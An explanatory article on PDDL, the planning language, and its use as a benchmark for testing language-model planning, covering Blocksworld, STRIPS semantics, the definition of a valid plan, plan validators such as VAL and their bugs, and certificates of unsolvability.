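# PDDL as a benchmark language for testing reasoning in AI systems

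## What PDDL is and how it became a test for AI models

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is a formal notation for tasks that require choosing a series of actions to reach a goal. A committee of researchers under Drew McDermott of Yale University wrote it in 1998 so that all the programs in a new contest could read the same problems. Since about 2022, researchers have also given PDDL tasks to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, and asked them for plans. PDDL suits this purpose because a simple program can check any proposed plan, and another can generate new tasks of any size.

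### States, actions, goals and plans

Automated planning is the field of AI that builds programs that work out a course of action in advance. Its best-known example is Blocksworld, which consists of a table, some toy blocks, and a robot hand that can hold one block at a time and can lift only blocks with nothing on top. Seipp, Torralba and Hoffmann's *PDDL Generators*, a collection of programs that produce planning tasks, traces the example to Terry Winograd's 1972 PhD thesis and a 1974 paper by Gerald Sussman.

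In one example, blocks A and B stand on a table, and block C sits on A. The task is to end up with A on B and B on C.

Planning researchers describe how things stand at one moment as a state, which is just the set of facts that are true then. At the start C is on A, A and B are on the table, nothing is on B or C, and the hand is empty. An action changes the state. Each action has preconditions (what must be true before the hand can take it) and effects (what it makes true or false). The goal is a condition on the final state, and a plan is a sequence of actions. A plan is valid if every action in it is possible when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end. This one is valid:

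1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C down on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

No shorter plan exists, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions, one to lift the block and one to set it down. A planner is a program that searches for valid plans for any task written in its notation, including tasks from worlds its programmers never thought about.

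This arrangement interested Sussman because it causes trouble for an obvious method, used by many planners of the early 1970s, of finishing one half of the goal before starting the other. A planner that begins with "A on B" clears C away and puts A on B, but B still has to go onto C and is now stuck under A. A planner that begins with "B on C" achieves that in two actions, but A is then at the bottom of a pile of three. Either way, the hand has to undo finished work, and the plan takes ten actions instead of six.

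Three blocks have 22 possible states, 13 with the hand empty and 9 with the hand holding a block. Ten blocks have 58,941,091 states with the hand empty. A planning language describes states indirectly, through facts and actions, so nobody has to list them all. The planner works out individual states as it searches.

The notation describes a classical planning problem. *Position* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026), a paper that urges more rigour in research on planning with LLMs, defines such a problem as a tuple ⟨S, s₀, S_G, A, f, c⟩. S is a finite set of states, s₀ the initial state, and S_G the set of states in which the goal holds. A is the set of actions, and A(s) is the subset applicable in state s. The function f gives the single state that results from an action, s′ = f(a, s), and c(a, s) is the action's cost, which is never negative. A solution is a sequence of applicable actions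 that leads from s₀ into S_G. In the three-block task, S has 22 members and S_G has one, the finished tower. A(s₀) has two, because at the start the hand can only unstack C or pick up B. Classical planning makes some strong assumptions, among them that the initial state is fully known and that an action always has the same result in the same state.

### One task, two files

A PDDL task has two parts, a domain and a problem. The domain contains the rules of one kind of world, meaning its predicates (the properties and relations that objects can have) and its possible actions. The problem describes one specific task in that world, called an instance, by giving its objects, initial state and goal. Patrik Haslum's guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* notes that the standard does not require separate files for the two parts, but most planners do. Separate files are convenient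 anyway, since one domain file can be used with any number of problem files.

Below is the four-action version of the Blocksworld domain from the 2000 planning competition. The code follows the file *4 Op-blocks world* but renames the variables and reorders the facts inside each action, which doesn't change what the actions do. It also adds comments, which in PDDL start with a semicolon and run to the end of the line.

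```
(define (domain blocks)
  (:requirements :strips)   ; uses only the simplest part of PDDL
  (:predicates
    (on ?b ?base)           ; block ?b is directly on block ?base
    (ontable ?b)            ; block ?b is on the table
    (clear ?b)              ; ?b has nothing on it and is not in the hand
    (handempty)             ; the hand holds nothing
    (holding ?b))           ; the hand holds block ?b

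  ; lift a block off the table
  (:action pick-up
    :parameters (?b)
    :precondition (and (handempty) (ontable ?b) (clear ?b))
    :effect (and (holding ?b)
                 (not (handempty))
                 (not (clear ?b))
                 (not (ontable ?b))))

  ; set the held block down on the table
  (:action put-down
    :parameters (?b)
    :precondition (holding ?b)
    :effect (and (ontable ?b)
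                 (clear ?b)
                 (handempty)
                 (not (holding ?b))))

  ; set the held block ?b on top of block ?base
  (:action stack
    :parameters (?b ?base)
    :precondition (and (clear ?base) (holding ?b))
    :effect (and (on ?b ?base)
                 (clear ?b)
                 (handempty)
                 (not (clear ?base))
                 (not (holding ?b))))

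  ; lift block ?b off block ?base
  (:action unstack
    :parameters (?b ?base)
    :precondition (and (handempty) (clear ?b) (on ?b ?base))
    :effect (and (clear ?base)
                 (holding ?b)
                 (not (on ?b ?base))
                 (not (clear ?b))
                 (not (handempty)))))
```

A name with a question mark is a variable, which a planner replaces with an actual block. `pick-up` is therefore a template that yields one concrete action per block. Its precondition is that the block is clear and on the table and the hand is empty. Its effect makes three facts false (the lines with `not`) and one fact true.

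Some rules of this world follow from the action definitions without being stated. For example, a block cannot be stacked on itself, because `stack` requires the first block to be in the hand and the second to be clear, and lifting a block makes it not clear.

The three-block task then needs only a short problem file:

```
(define (problem three-blocks)
  (:domain blocks)
  (:objects a b c)
  (:init (ontable a) (ontable b) (on c a)   ; C sits on A
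         (clear b) (clear c) (handempty))
  (:goal (and (on a b) (on b c))))
```

The `:init` section lists the facts that are true at the start, and any fact not listed is false. `(clear a)` is not listed, so A is not clear and the hand cannot pick it up yet. The goal lists two facts that must be true at the end and does not specify the others.

Haslum's guide explains that predicates in PDDL have no intrinsic meaning, apart from the special symbol for equality. The predicate `on` gets its meaning only from the actions that change it and the facts in the initial state. If someone replaced `on` with `xq7` throughout both files, a planner would find the same plans as before. A language model might not, because its training text contained the English word "on" many times.

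### From STRIPS to a shared language

The style of these action definitions goes back to STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which dates from the same period as the institute's work on Shakey, an early mobile robot. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) first described the program in a technical note, and Fikes and Nilsson (1971) brought it to a wider audience in a journal article. STRIPS started from a "world model", a collection of logical formulas, and searched for a sequence of operators that would turn it into a model from which a theorem prover could derive the goal.

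STRIPS worked backward from the goal, keeping its subgoals on a stack and always working on the top one. Katz and colleagues classify it as sound but incomplete, meaning that any plan it returned was valid, but it sometimes failed to find a plan when one existed. Today the name mostly refers to the simplest fragment of PDDL, in which preconditions are lists of facts and effects add or delete facts. The Blocksworld file declares this fragment with `:strips` at the top.

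Over the next decades planning researchers built many planners, and many languages to go with them, which made the planners hard to compare. The first International Planning Competition (IPC), at a conference in Pittsburgh in June 1998, needed a common language. Its manual, *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), gives the aim as expressing the "physics" of a domain: what predicates there are, what actions are possible, and what those actions do. It leaves out "advice", meaning hints about which actions to use for which goals. In Blocksworld, advice might be "build towers from the bottom up"; the domain file above contains no such hint. The committee knew that most planners of the time needed advice. It conceded that the notation had an "almost perverse aura of neutrality" and suggested a way of attaching hints that other planners could ignore.

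The committee left advice out of the language to be fair to different planners. This also makes PDDL suitable for testing reasoning, because it gives the solver the rules of a world but no guidance on how to solve problems in it.

Five planners took part in the 1998 competition. According to the results page of the International Planning Competition, the first round included 140 STRIPS problems, 52 of which no planner solved. The organisers found no clear overall winner. One planner solved the most problems in the first round, another solved the most in the second, and a third was fastest on the problems it solved. McDermott (2000), in *The 1998 AI Planning Systems Competition*, reports that an attempt to go beyond STRIPS-like problems failed because of technical and organisational difficulties. He still thought the contest had confirmed substantial progress in parts of the field.

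McDermott contributed a domain called Mystery to that contest. It was a package-delivery domain disguised, as Howe and Dahlman recount in *AIPS Competitions*, by giving its objects and operators names with no useful meaning. Language-model researchers used the same trick a quarter of a century later.

The competition has run every two or three years since, and organisers introduce new domains. *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024) describes seven new domains for the classical track alone, including the Rubik's Cube, a board game in which the maze changes between moves, and fitting a quantum algorithm onto quantum hardware. For the numeric tracks of the 2026 competition, organisers kept both domains and problems secret until evaluation so that nobody could tune a planner to them.

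### Satisficing, optimal and coverage

The competition also supplied the usual ways of counting success. Since 2004 it has run separate contests for optimal and satisficing planning. In optimal planning, the planner must find a plan with the lowest total cost, which is the shortest plan if all actions cost the same. In satisficing planning, any valid plan counts. The six-action plan for the three blocks is optimal, while the ten-action detour is valid but not optimal.

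The 2023 organisers still rewarded satisficing planners for avoiding detours. Taitler and colleagues explain that a solved task earned C\*/C points, where C is the cost of the planner's cheapest plan and C\* is the cost of a reference plan. With the six-action plan as the reference, the detour would earn 0.6 points in the satisficing contest and none in the optimal contest.

Coverage, a cruder measure, is the number of instances for which a system produced a valid plan. In satisficing planning, the six-action and ten-action plans count equally toward coverage, so studies that report only coverage do not measure the quality of valid plans.

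### Why language-model researchers took it up

By 2023 there was much enthusiasm about LLMs' ability to plan, but Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023), in *PlanBench*, were sceptical of the evidence, most of which came from common-sense tasks. A model asked how to make a cup of tea will list sensible steps, but its training text contains many descriptions of tea-making, so a correct answer does not show whether the model planned the steps or retrieved them.

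To address this, they borrowed domains from the planning competition. Every PlanBench prompt opens with a description of the domain, including the preconditions and effects of its actions. A test designer can therefore set limits that everyday text never mentions, and a model that only repeats what people usually do will break them. PDDL also let the researchers mark plans without human judgement. A planner helps produce the questions, and a program called a validator checks whether each plan is valid for its instance. The first release used Blocksworld and a package-delivery domain called Logistics. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, found valid plans for 206 of 600 Blocksworld instances, but that result is now outdated.

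Moving from tea to blocks doesn't fully rule out retrieval, though. Blocksworld has been a textbook example for half a century, and a model may well have read solved instances of it. The ordinary names are also a problem, because a reader who knows what a truck is already has some idea what `drive` does. To address this second problem, Valmeekam and colleagues included versions of both domains with the names replaced by misleading words or random strings. A conventional planner treats the original and renamed versions as the same task.

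In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) make a more ambitious case for PDDL as a test of reasoning. They call planning an ideal testbed because solutions can be verified against a formal specification, difficulty can be scaled from trivial to extremely hard, and the domains are diverse, ranging from puzzles to elevator control and manufacturing. They conclude that "strong performance signals genuine reasoning ability rather than simply task memorization". The strongest model they tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 245 of 360 new tasks, against 234 for the best conventional planner.

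The first two properties are fairly secure. The scale of test instances has grown a lot since PlanBench, whose Blocksworld instances had at most 5 blocks and optimal plans of at most 16 steps. Corrêa and colleagues used instances with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps.

Inferring that a model reasons because it solves these tasks depends mostly on the diversity of the domains, which is also the property most open to doubt. The organisers of the 2023 competition themselves warn that their selection of domains is "by no means a representative of all possible tasks". A domain may also require little planning. Katz and colleagues point out that every Blocksworld instance can be solved by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom. This recipe happens to produce the optimal six-action plan for the three blocks, and it produces a valid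 plan for 477 blocks with no search, though with a lot of careful bookkeeping. A model that knows the recipe can therefore achieve high coverage in Blocksworld without having to discover a plan, and Katz and colleagues caution against generalising from such domains to planning as a whole.

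## What it means for a plan to be valid

Coverage is the number of valid plans, so a coverage score is only as clear as the definition of "valid". The everyday meaning of the word leaves unclear whether one impossible step makes an otherwise good plan invalid, or whether a plan may include a trip from a place to itself. The semantics of PDDL, the mathematical rules that determine what a PDDL file describes, settle such cases using little more than sets of facts.

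### Ground actions and states

Filling every variable of an action template with an object produces a ground action, such as `(stack b c)`. With three blocks, `pick-up` and `put-down` have three ground actions each, and `stack` and `unstack` have nine each, 24 in total. Six of these pair a block with itself, as in `(stack a a)`, and can never happen. *The Universal PDDL Domain* (Haslum and Corrêa, 2024) writes out the same three-block task in full and lists only the other 18.

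In STRIPS, a ground action *a* consists of three sets of facts: pre(*a*) contains the facts it requires, del(*a*) the facts it makes false, and add(*a*) the facts it makes true. For `(unstack c a)`, which lifts C off A, the sets are:

- pre: `(handempty)`, `(clear c)`, `(on c a)`
- del: `(handempty)`, `(clear c)`, `(on c a)`
- add: `(holding c)`, `(clear a)`

A state *s* is also a set of facts. Under the closed-world assumption, every fact outside the set is false. In the 1998 manual by Ghallab and colleagues, a domain could drop this assumption by declaring `:open-world`, so that a missing fact was not necessarily false.

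A slip in Haslum and Corrêa's paper illustrates the force of this convention. Their printed initial state for the three blocks omits the fact that the hand is empty. A human reader supplies it without noticing. Under the closed-world assumption, though, the hand is not empty, and it isn't holding a block either, so it can neither lift anything nor put anything down. The task as printed has no solution. (The slip doesn't affect the paper's argument, which concerns how general a PDDL domain can be.)

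Formally, any set of facts counts as a state, even an impossible one in which the hand is empty and also holds A. The 18 actions involve 16 different facts, so there are 65,536 such states. Only 22 of them can be reached from the start of the three-block task, and these are the 22 possible states counted earlier.

### The transition rule

The standard formal account comes from Fox and Long (2003), in *PDDL2.1*, the paper that extended the language to numbers and time. An action is applicable in a state if its precondition holds there. In STRIPS this means that pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, so every required fact is in the state. The next state is then

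*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

An action produces the next state by removing the facts it deletes from the current state, then putting in the facts it adds. If its precondition does not hold, the next state is undefined. Fox and Long's formula also covers several actions at the same instant.

An action changes only the facts listed in its effects. When the hand lifts C, block B remains on the table, although the domain file contains no rule for this. This convention, called the STRIPS assumption, saves domain authors from listing everything an action leaves unchanged.

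A plan is a sequence of ground actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ. Each action *a*ᵢ changes the state from *s*ᵢ₋₁ to *s*ᵢ, beginning with the initial state *s*₀. The plan is executable if every *a*ᵢ is applicable in *s*ᵢ₋₁, and it is valid if it is executable and the goal holds in the final state *s*ₙ. An empty plan is valid if the goal already holds in *s*₀.

These definitions are short even in machine-readable form. *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, by Abdulaziz and Lammich, gives them in Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking mathematical proofs. The definition of applying an action takes 3 lines, and the definition of a valid plan takes 50.

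### The six-action plan, state by state

The table runs the plan for the three blocks through the transition rule.

| Action | Facts removed | Facts added | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | ontable a, ontable b, on c a, clear b, clear c, handempty |
| 1. unstack c a | on c a, clear c, handempty | holding c, clear a | ontable a, ontable b, clear a, clear b, holding c |
| 2. put-down c | holding c | ontable c, clear c, handempty | ontable a, ontable b, ontable c, clear a, clear b, clear c, handempty |
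| 3. pick-up b | ontable b, clear b, handempty | holding b | ontable a, ontable c, clear a, clear c, holding b |
| 4. stack b c | holding b, clear c | on b c, clear b, handempty | ontable a, ontable c, on b c, clear a, clear b, handempty |
| 5. pick-up a | ontable a, clear a, handempty | holding a | ontable c, on b c, clear b, holding a |
| 6. stack a b | holding a, clear b | on a b, clear a, handempty | ontable c, on b c, on a b, clear a, handempty |

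Each action's precondition holds in the row above it. For instance, step 5 requires A to be on the table and clear, and the hand to be empty, and all three facts appear in the state after step 4. The last state contains both goal facts, `on a b` and `on b c`, so the plan is valid. The state's three other facts are not part of the goal and do not affect validity.

### Three wrong answers

Suppose a plan starts with `(pick-up a)`. A is on the table and the hand is empty, but C is on top of A, so `(clear a)` is not in the initial state and the precondition fails. The plan is not executable, so it is invalid even if the six correct actions follow, which would reach the goal on their own.

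A domain can be written so that an action is legal even when it has no effect. In the briefcase example from the 1998 PDDL manual, a plan can include putting an object into a briefcase that is somewhere else, and nothing happens, because the shared location is a condition on the effect and not a precondition. In Blocksworld, all conditions are preconditions, so an action with an unmet condition makes the plan invalid.

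Another wrong answer gets A onto B but leaves B off C:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C down.
3. Pick up A.
4. Stack A on B.

Every precondition holds, so this plan is executable. It ends with B and C on the table and A on B. `(on b c)` is missing from that state and therefore false, so the plan is invalid. The goal is still reachable from that state, because the valid ten-action detour from the previous section begins with these same four actions. Adding `(unstack a b)` after the six correct actions also makes an invalid plan, because the goal holds after step 6 but not at the end.

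The last wrong answer begins with `(move-to-table c a)`. The domain defines only `pick-up`, `put-down`, `stack` and `unstack`, so this line has no precondition to test and no effects to apply, even though a person would understand it. `(stack a)` has the same problem because it gives only one of the two blocks that `stack` requires. Abdulaziz and Lammich's checker therefore looks up the action's name first, then tests whether the arguments fit, and then tests the precondition.

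The three kinds of failure can have different consequences in an experiment. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, gave language-model agents tasks in English and checked every action against a hidden PDDL model. When an agent acted step by step, a call to a non-existent action returned an error message and changed nothing, while a real action with a false precondition ended the attempt. They justify ending the attempt by analogy with a deployed system, where such an action would be unsafe, illegal or physically impossible. Violated preconditions ended most of the failed step-by-step attempts.

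### Driving from Paris to Paris

The transition rule removes facts before it adds them. In Blocksworld the order never matters, because no possible action deletes and adds the same fact. It does matter in a domain with an action like this one:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?truck ?from ?to)
  :precondition (at ?truck ?from)
  :effect (and (not (at ?truck ?from))
               (at ?truck ?to)))
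```

The `drive` action does not require the two places to differ, so if a truck `t1` is in Paris, a plan may contain `(drive t1 paris paris)`. The precondition holds, and the effect both deletes and adds `(at t1 paris)`. The course page *Logistics Planning in PDDL* has an action of the same form for flying aeroplanes.

In ordinary logic, an effect that both deletes and adds the fact that a truck is in Paris is a contradiction. Under Fox and Long's rule, the deletion applies before the addition, so the truck is still in Paris. Abdulaziz and Lammich adopt the same rule in *Semantics of AI Planning Languages* and observe that people seem to agree on it. Haslum and Corrêa also build it into their general-purpose domain, where an action removes a fact only if it does not also add it.

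PDDL's rule of deleting before adding is a convention, and other formalisms differ. Nebel (2000), in *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms*, makes the result of an action undefined whenever its effects contradict each other, so any plan in which the truck drives from Paris to Paris is invalid. *Duality in STRIPS planning* (2013) adds first and deletes second because this makes its theory more elegant. Under that order, the same trip would leave the truck with no location, and it could never drive again because `drive` requires a starting place.

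In *Formal Definition of Planning*, course slides from the University of Basel, Helmert and Röger (2025) call PDDL's choice somewhat arbitrary but useful in applications. The choice does not cover an action that assigns two different values to the same number, such as a fuel level. Fox and Long's definitions exclude such actions altogether.

A domain author can forbid pointless trips by adding a precondition. The briefcase action in the 1998 manual, for example, requires that the two places differ. Some planners impose a similar restriction themselves. Kvarnström and Haslum report in *Planning Domains and Problem Instances in PDDL* that these planners never use the same object for two parameters of an action. This avoids useless moves but can make a solvable problem unsolvable for them. On a grid whose coordinates are `p1`, `p2` and so on, such a planner could not make a legitimate move to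 column `p2`, row `p2`. The restriction comes from the planner rather than PDDL, so a plan that breaks it can still be valid.

In a test of language models, a trip from Paris to Paris only adds one action to the plan. This does not affect coverage, but it lowers the plan's score in a contest that rewards shorter plans.

### What follows from the definition

Once the order of deleting and adding is fixed, everyone who applies the definition correctly reaches the same verdict on a plan. A ground action has one pre, one del and one add set, so an applicable action leads from a given state to a single next state. Since the initial state is also fixed, an executable plan passes through only one sequence of states, and the goal either holds in the last state or does not.

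The definition also makes an answer key unnecessary, since it refers only to the domain, the instance and the proposed plan. This is useful because even the three-block task has infinitely many valid plans. For instance, the hand can pick up a block from the table and put it back any number of times before it starts work. A marker who compared answers with a single stored solution would reject every other valid plan, including ones that the test's designer never thought of.

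Checking a plan's validity is less helpful when a model answers that no plan exists. One valid plan would refute that answer, but a failed plan doesn't confirm it because another plan might work. To confirm it, a test designer needs a proof that covers every possible plan, or an instance built to be unsolvable.

Checking a plan takes much less computation than finding one. In Blocksworld, an action has at most three preconditions to look up and at most five facts to change. Checking the six-action plan takes 41 such operations, plus two more for the goal, and checking a plan of 1,000 actions takes at most 8,000 plus the goal. The checker never has to search the possible states, which number more than 100 million with just ten blocks, counting those in which the hand holds a block. It also only has to build the ground actions that appear in the plan, while the largest Blocksworld instances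 mentioned earlier, with 477 blocks, have 456,012 ground actions in total. Each step can take more work to check in domains with richer preconditions. If an action requires something to be true of every object, the checker may have to look at every object at that step.

When a plan is not executable, the definition also identifies the first step that fails and the facts missing at that point. This is more informative than simply marking the plan wrong, but the failing step may come after the actual mistake. Suppose a plan unstacks C from A, stacks C on B, and then tries to pick up B. The third action fails because B is no longer clear. Most people would place the mistake at the second action, when C went onto B instead of the table, but that action was legal, so the checker does not flag it.

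Finally, the verdict does not change if someone renames the symbols. Let *r* be a renaming of the objects, predicates and actions that never gives two of them the same new name, and apply it to the domain, the instance and the plan. A precondition holds after the renaming exactly when it held before:

pre(*a*) ⊆ *s* if and only if *r*(pre(*a*)) ⊆ *r*(*s*)

The renamed action also leads to the renamed next state:

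*r*((*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)) = (*r*(*s*) \ *r*(del(*a*))) ∪ *r*(add(*a*))

Each step of the renamed plan therefore corresponds to a step of the original, and the renamed plan reaches the goal if and only if the original does. This is true whether the new names are meaningless or misleading. If `pick-up` and `put-down` swap names throughout the domain, a valid plan stays valid when the same swap is made in the plan.

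Renaming must keep different names distinct. If both `ontable` and `clear` became `xq7`, the initial state would contain `(xq7 a)` because A is on the table, and this one fact would satisfy both requirements for picking A up. The hand could then take A from under C. A proper renaming doesn't change the task's structure, so apart from ordinary variation between attempts, any change in a model's score must come from how the model handles the names. Researchers have used this property in experiments.

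### What a verdict leaves open

A valid plan works in the model that the PDDL files describe, but it may not work in the real world. According to the University of Maryland's *Lecture slides for Acting, Planning, and Learning*, a model is unlikely to match perfectly the environment where the plan is carried out. For example, Blocksworld has no gravity, so a plan that builds a single tower of 477 blocks can be valid, although a real tower would fall over long before it was finished.

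Mistakes in the files have the same effect. Suppose the Blocksworld domain omitted the line in `stack` that makes the lower block no longer clear. The hand could then put two blocks directly on top of the same block, and a correct checker would accept the plan. PDDL also does little to prevent nonsensical initial states. Haslum and Corrêa cite earlier work that criticises the language because a domain cannot always state which initial states and goals are intended. A problem file can therefore declare that A is on B and B is on A, and a checker will still judge every plan for it as valid or invalid.

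Validity also does not depend on how a plan was found. A model may have looked ahead, remembered the plan from a textbook, followed a known recipe or guessed. Guessing can realistically succeed on small instances. A solver that picked at random among the applicable actions would face 2, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 choices along the six-action plan, and would find the plan about once in 216 attempts. The chance of guessing correctly soon becomes negligible as plans get longer, but a model can still produce a long plan by following a recipe.

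Reading the model's own explanation does not solve this problem, because the explanation may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer. For this reason, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues calculate all their measures from the actions alone. A failed plan can be just as hard to interpret. A model might choose a sound strategy for 477 blocks, lose track of one block at step 900, and receive the same verdict as a model whose first action was impossible.

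## Checking plans by machine and how far to trust the checkers

To score plans, researchers run a program, usually one called VAL, that checks them against the mathematical definition of validity. The program can contain mistakes that the definition does not.

### VAL, the usual checker

VAL takes a domain file, a problem file and one or more plans. It checks the grammar of the files and the types of the objects, then runs each plan from the initial state and reports whether the plan is valid. Its developers built it for the third planning competition, in 2002, where the planners produced several thousand plans (Howey, Long and Fox, *VAL*, 2004). That contest also introduced PDDL2.1's timed actions. McDermott had written a simple validator for the original PDDL, but it accepted only plans whose actions come one after another.

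Howey and colleagues also wanted to make PDDL easier to understand. Few people read a formal semantics in detail, but planner developers can find out what the language means by writing a small plan and seeing whether the validator, VAL, accepts it.

When a precondition fails, VAL can suggest a repair. Its home page at King's College London gives the example of an action for reading a book. The action requires either that Bob has the book and it is open, or that the book is not worth reading. If Bob has a book worth reading but it is closed, VAL suggests making `book-open` true or `book-is-worth-reading` false.

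Language-model researchers could adopt VAL unchanged because it needs only the PDDL files and a list of actions, which can come from any source. Valmeekam and colleagues used it in PlanBench, and Corrêa and colleagues cite it in their evaluation. Katz and colleagues note that the planutils software package installs ready-to-run plan validators and dozens of planners.

### Bugs in the checkers

VAL's home page gives "no warranty as to its reliability", and some plans are difficult to check. In PDDL2.1, a quantity such as a battery's charge can change continuously during an action, and the action may require the charge to stay above a limit throughout. Howey and colleagues give the example of a condition, t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0, that must hold between times 0 and 3. The expression equals 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but −1 at time 1. VAL has to analyse the polynomial, because a checker that looked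 only at the two ends would accept an invalid plan.

The bugs that Abdulaziz and Lammich reported in 2018 were in much simpler parts. VAL sometimes confused two different facts when it checked a precondition. In their example, an action needs the fact `(P OA OB)`, the state contains only `(P O AOB)`, and VAL accepts the action. VAL may have joined the object names without a space, which would make the two facts look the same. If so, the usual numbered names are safe because each begins with a letter, so `b1 b12` and `b11 b2` stay different when joined. Irregular names could collide, as `a bc` and `ab c` would both become `abc`.

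VAL also sometimes rejected a valid plan that contained an action with no preconditions, and it crashed on 111 instances from past competitions. Abdulaziz and Lammich's results cover 1,374 plans, in 27 domains, that a second validator accepted. All 111 crashes were in seven of those domains. A script that tests language models and counts a crash as a failed plan would unfairly lower a model's score in those seven domains.

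The second validator was INVAL, which Patrik Haslum wrote in Lisp. According to its notes, he meant it to complement VAL and to be a simple implementation of PDDL's semantics, "rather than capable and efficient". A user can be more confident in a verdict when both programs agree on it, while a disagreement means that one of them has a bug or the language definition is ambiguous. INVAL does not handle timed plans, and it is slow. On one competition domain its slowest check took 50 seconds, against about half a second for VAL. It also has bugs. Abdulaziz and Lammich found that, with its type checker on, it never finishes on a domain with circular type definitions.

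Comparing two programs can miss a mistake that both share, so Abdulaziz and Lammich proved their own validator correct. They started from their short definition of a valid plan, written in the proof-checking program Isabelle/HOL. The definition's rule for applying an action takes 3 lines, against 23 in INVAL and 75 in VAL, so a person can read the whole definition and compare it with the intended meaning. They then wrote a faster program and proved that it accepts a problem and a plan if and only if the problem is well formed and the plan is valid under the definition. Isabelle translated this program into executable code, which ran much faster than INVAL and close to VAL's speed on most domains.

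The proof covers the STRIPS fragment plus types, constants, equality, action costs, and "not", "or" and "implies" in preconditions. Abdulaziz and Lammich say this is enough for the vast majority of competition benchmarks. The proof leaves out timed actions and most uses of numbers. It also leaves out the parser, which reads the PDDL files, so a mistake there could still produce a wrong verdict.

None of the cases in which VAL accepted an invalid plan came from the competition benchmarks, so the published evidence gives little reason to doubt scores on ordinary competition-style domains, apart from the crashes. Test designers who invent new domains can be less sure of VAL's results, and running a second validator takes very little effort.

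### Ambiguity in timed plans

Sometimes two validators disagree although neither has a bug. This happens most easily with PDDL2.1's timed actions, which may overlap. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, use an example with two lifts:

- From second 0 to second 1, lift 1 opens its door.
- From 0.75 to 1.25, a passenger boards lift 0.
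- At 1.25, another passenger starts boarding lift 1.
- At 1.5, lift 0 starts to close its door.

The semantics splits each action into a start, an end and a condition that must hold in between, such as the door staying open while someone boards. Facts change only at the starts and ends. At 1.25 one passenger finishes boarding as the other begins, which PDDL allows because the two events concern different facts. It forbids simultaneous events that interfere, such as one making true a fact that the other needs, because the outcome would depend on their order.

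The definition by Fox and Long requires interfering events to be at least a fixed interval apart but does not specify its length. VAL lets the user set the interval, with a default of 0.01, and treats events closer together than that as simultaneous. Suppose boarding can start only if the door is already open, the door finishes opening at 1.000, and a passenger starts boarding at 1.005. VAL rejects this plan by default. Abdulaziz and Koller require only that the gap be greater than zero, so the plan is valid under their definition.

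Abdulaziz and Lammich mention an ambiguity in PDDL's types. The language lets an author declare that something is "either" of several types, and validators differ on what this means. Suppose an action accepts a truck or a train, and an object is declared as either a truck or a boat. Under Abdulaziz and Lammich's reading, the action does not accept the object, because it must accept every type the object might have.

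Abdulaziz and Koller built a validator for timed plans and proved in Isabelle that it matches their definition of a valid plan. It agreed with VAL on every plan they tested for domains from the 2014 competition, and never took more than a second. The ambiguity about gaps therefore made no difference to those plans. It could matter for plans in which a language model chooses the times, so a benchmark with timed actions should state the smallest gap it allows.

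### Claims that no plan is shorter, or that none exists

Running a plan quickly shows whether it works, but not whether it is optimal, meaning that no other plan has a lower total cost. Katz and colleagues note that checking optimality is PSPACE-complete in general. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long the computation takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and no known method solves them all in a reasonable time. Deciding whether a task has any plan is just as hard.

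Competition organisers have mostly handled such claims by penalising planners caught making false ones. Planners in the optimal contest face disqualification if they return a suboptimal plan. The first contest for proving tasks unsolvable, in 2016, discouraged guessing by disqualifying a planner from a whole domain if it wrongly declared a task there unsolvable.

These rules do not catch every mistake. One kind of planner turns the question "is there a plan of length n?" into a logical formula and gives it to a solver. Abdulaziz and Kurz (2020), in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, proved such a translation correct and used it to test a leading planner of this kind. The planner sometimes reported that no plan of a certain length existed when one did. A test of language models that takes its optimal lengths from a planner with such a bug can mark a model's shorter plan as impossible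 or an unnecessarily long one as optimal.

### Certificates

A planner can instead supply evidence that a separate program checks. Suppose the three-block task had the impossible goal of A on B and B on A. A certificate that no plan exists is a set of states S with three properties:

1. S contains the initial state.
2. S contains no goal state.
3. Every action that is applicable in a state in S leads to another state in S.

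A task is unsolvable if some set of states S contains the initial state but no goal state, and no action leads out of S. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, call such a set an inductive certificate. Here S can be the 22 states that the blocks can reach. The checker finds the initial state in the list, confirms that no state contains both goal facts, and tries the 24 ground actions in each state, 528 combinations in all, to confirm that none leads to a state outside the list. The result does not depend on the planner that wrote the list being correct. Every unsolvable task has an inductive certificate, because the set of all reachable states always qualifies.

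With ten blocks, the list would have more than 100 million entries, so practical certificates describe S with a formula. *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning*, by Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, gives an example from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a person pushes boxes to marked squares. If a box stands against an outer wall and its goal is not along that wall, the puzzle has no solution, because the person would have to stand inside the wall to push the box away from it. "The box is somewhere along this wall" briefly describes a large set of states, and that set has all three properties.

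The formula must also exclude impossible states from which an action reaches the goal. For the impossible block goal, the formula "every state except those in which A is on B and B is on A" has the first two properties but not the third. It includes an impossible state in which A is on B, A is clear, and the hand is holding B, and from there `(stack b a)` reaches the goal. The checker would reject this certificate even though the task is unsolvable.

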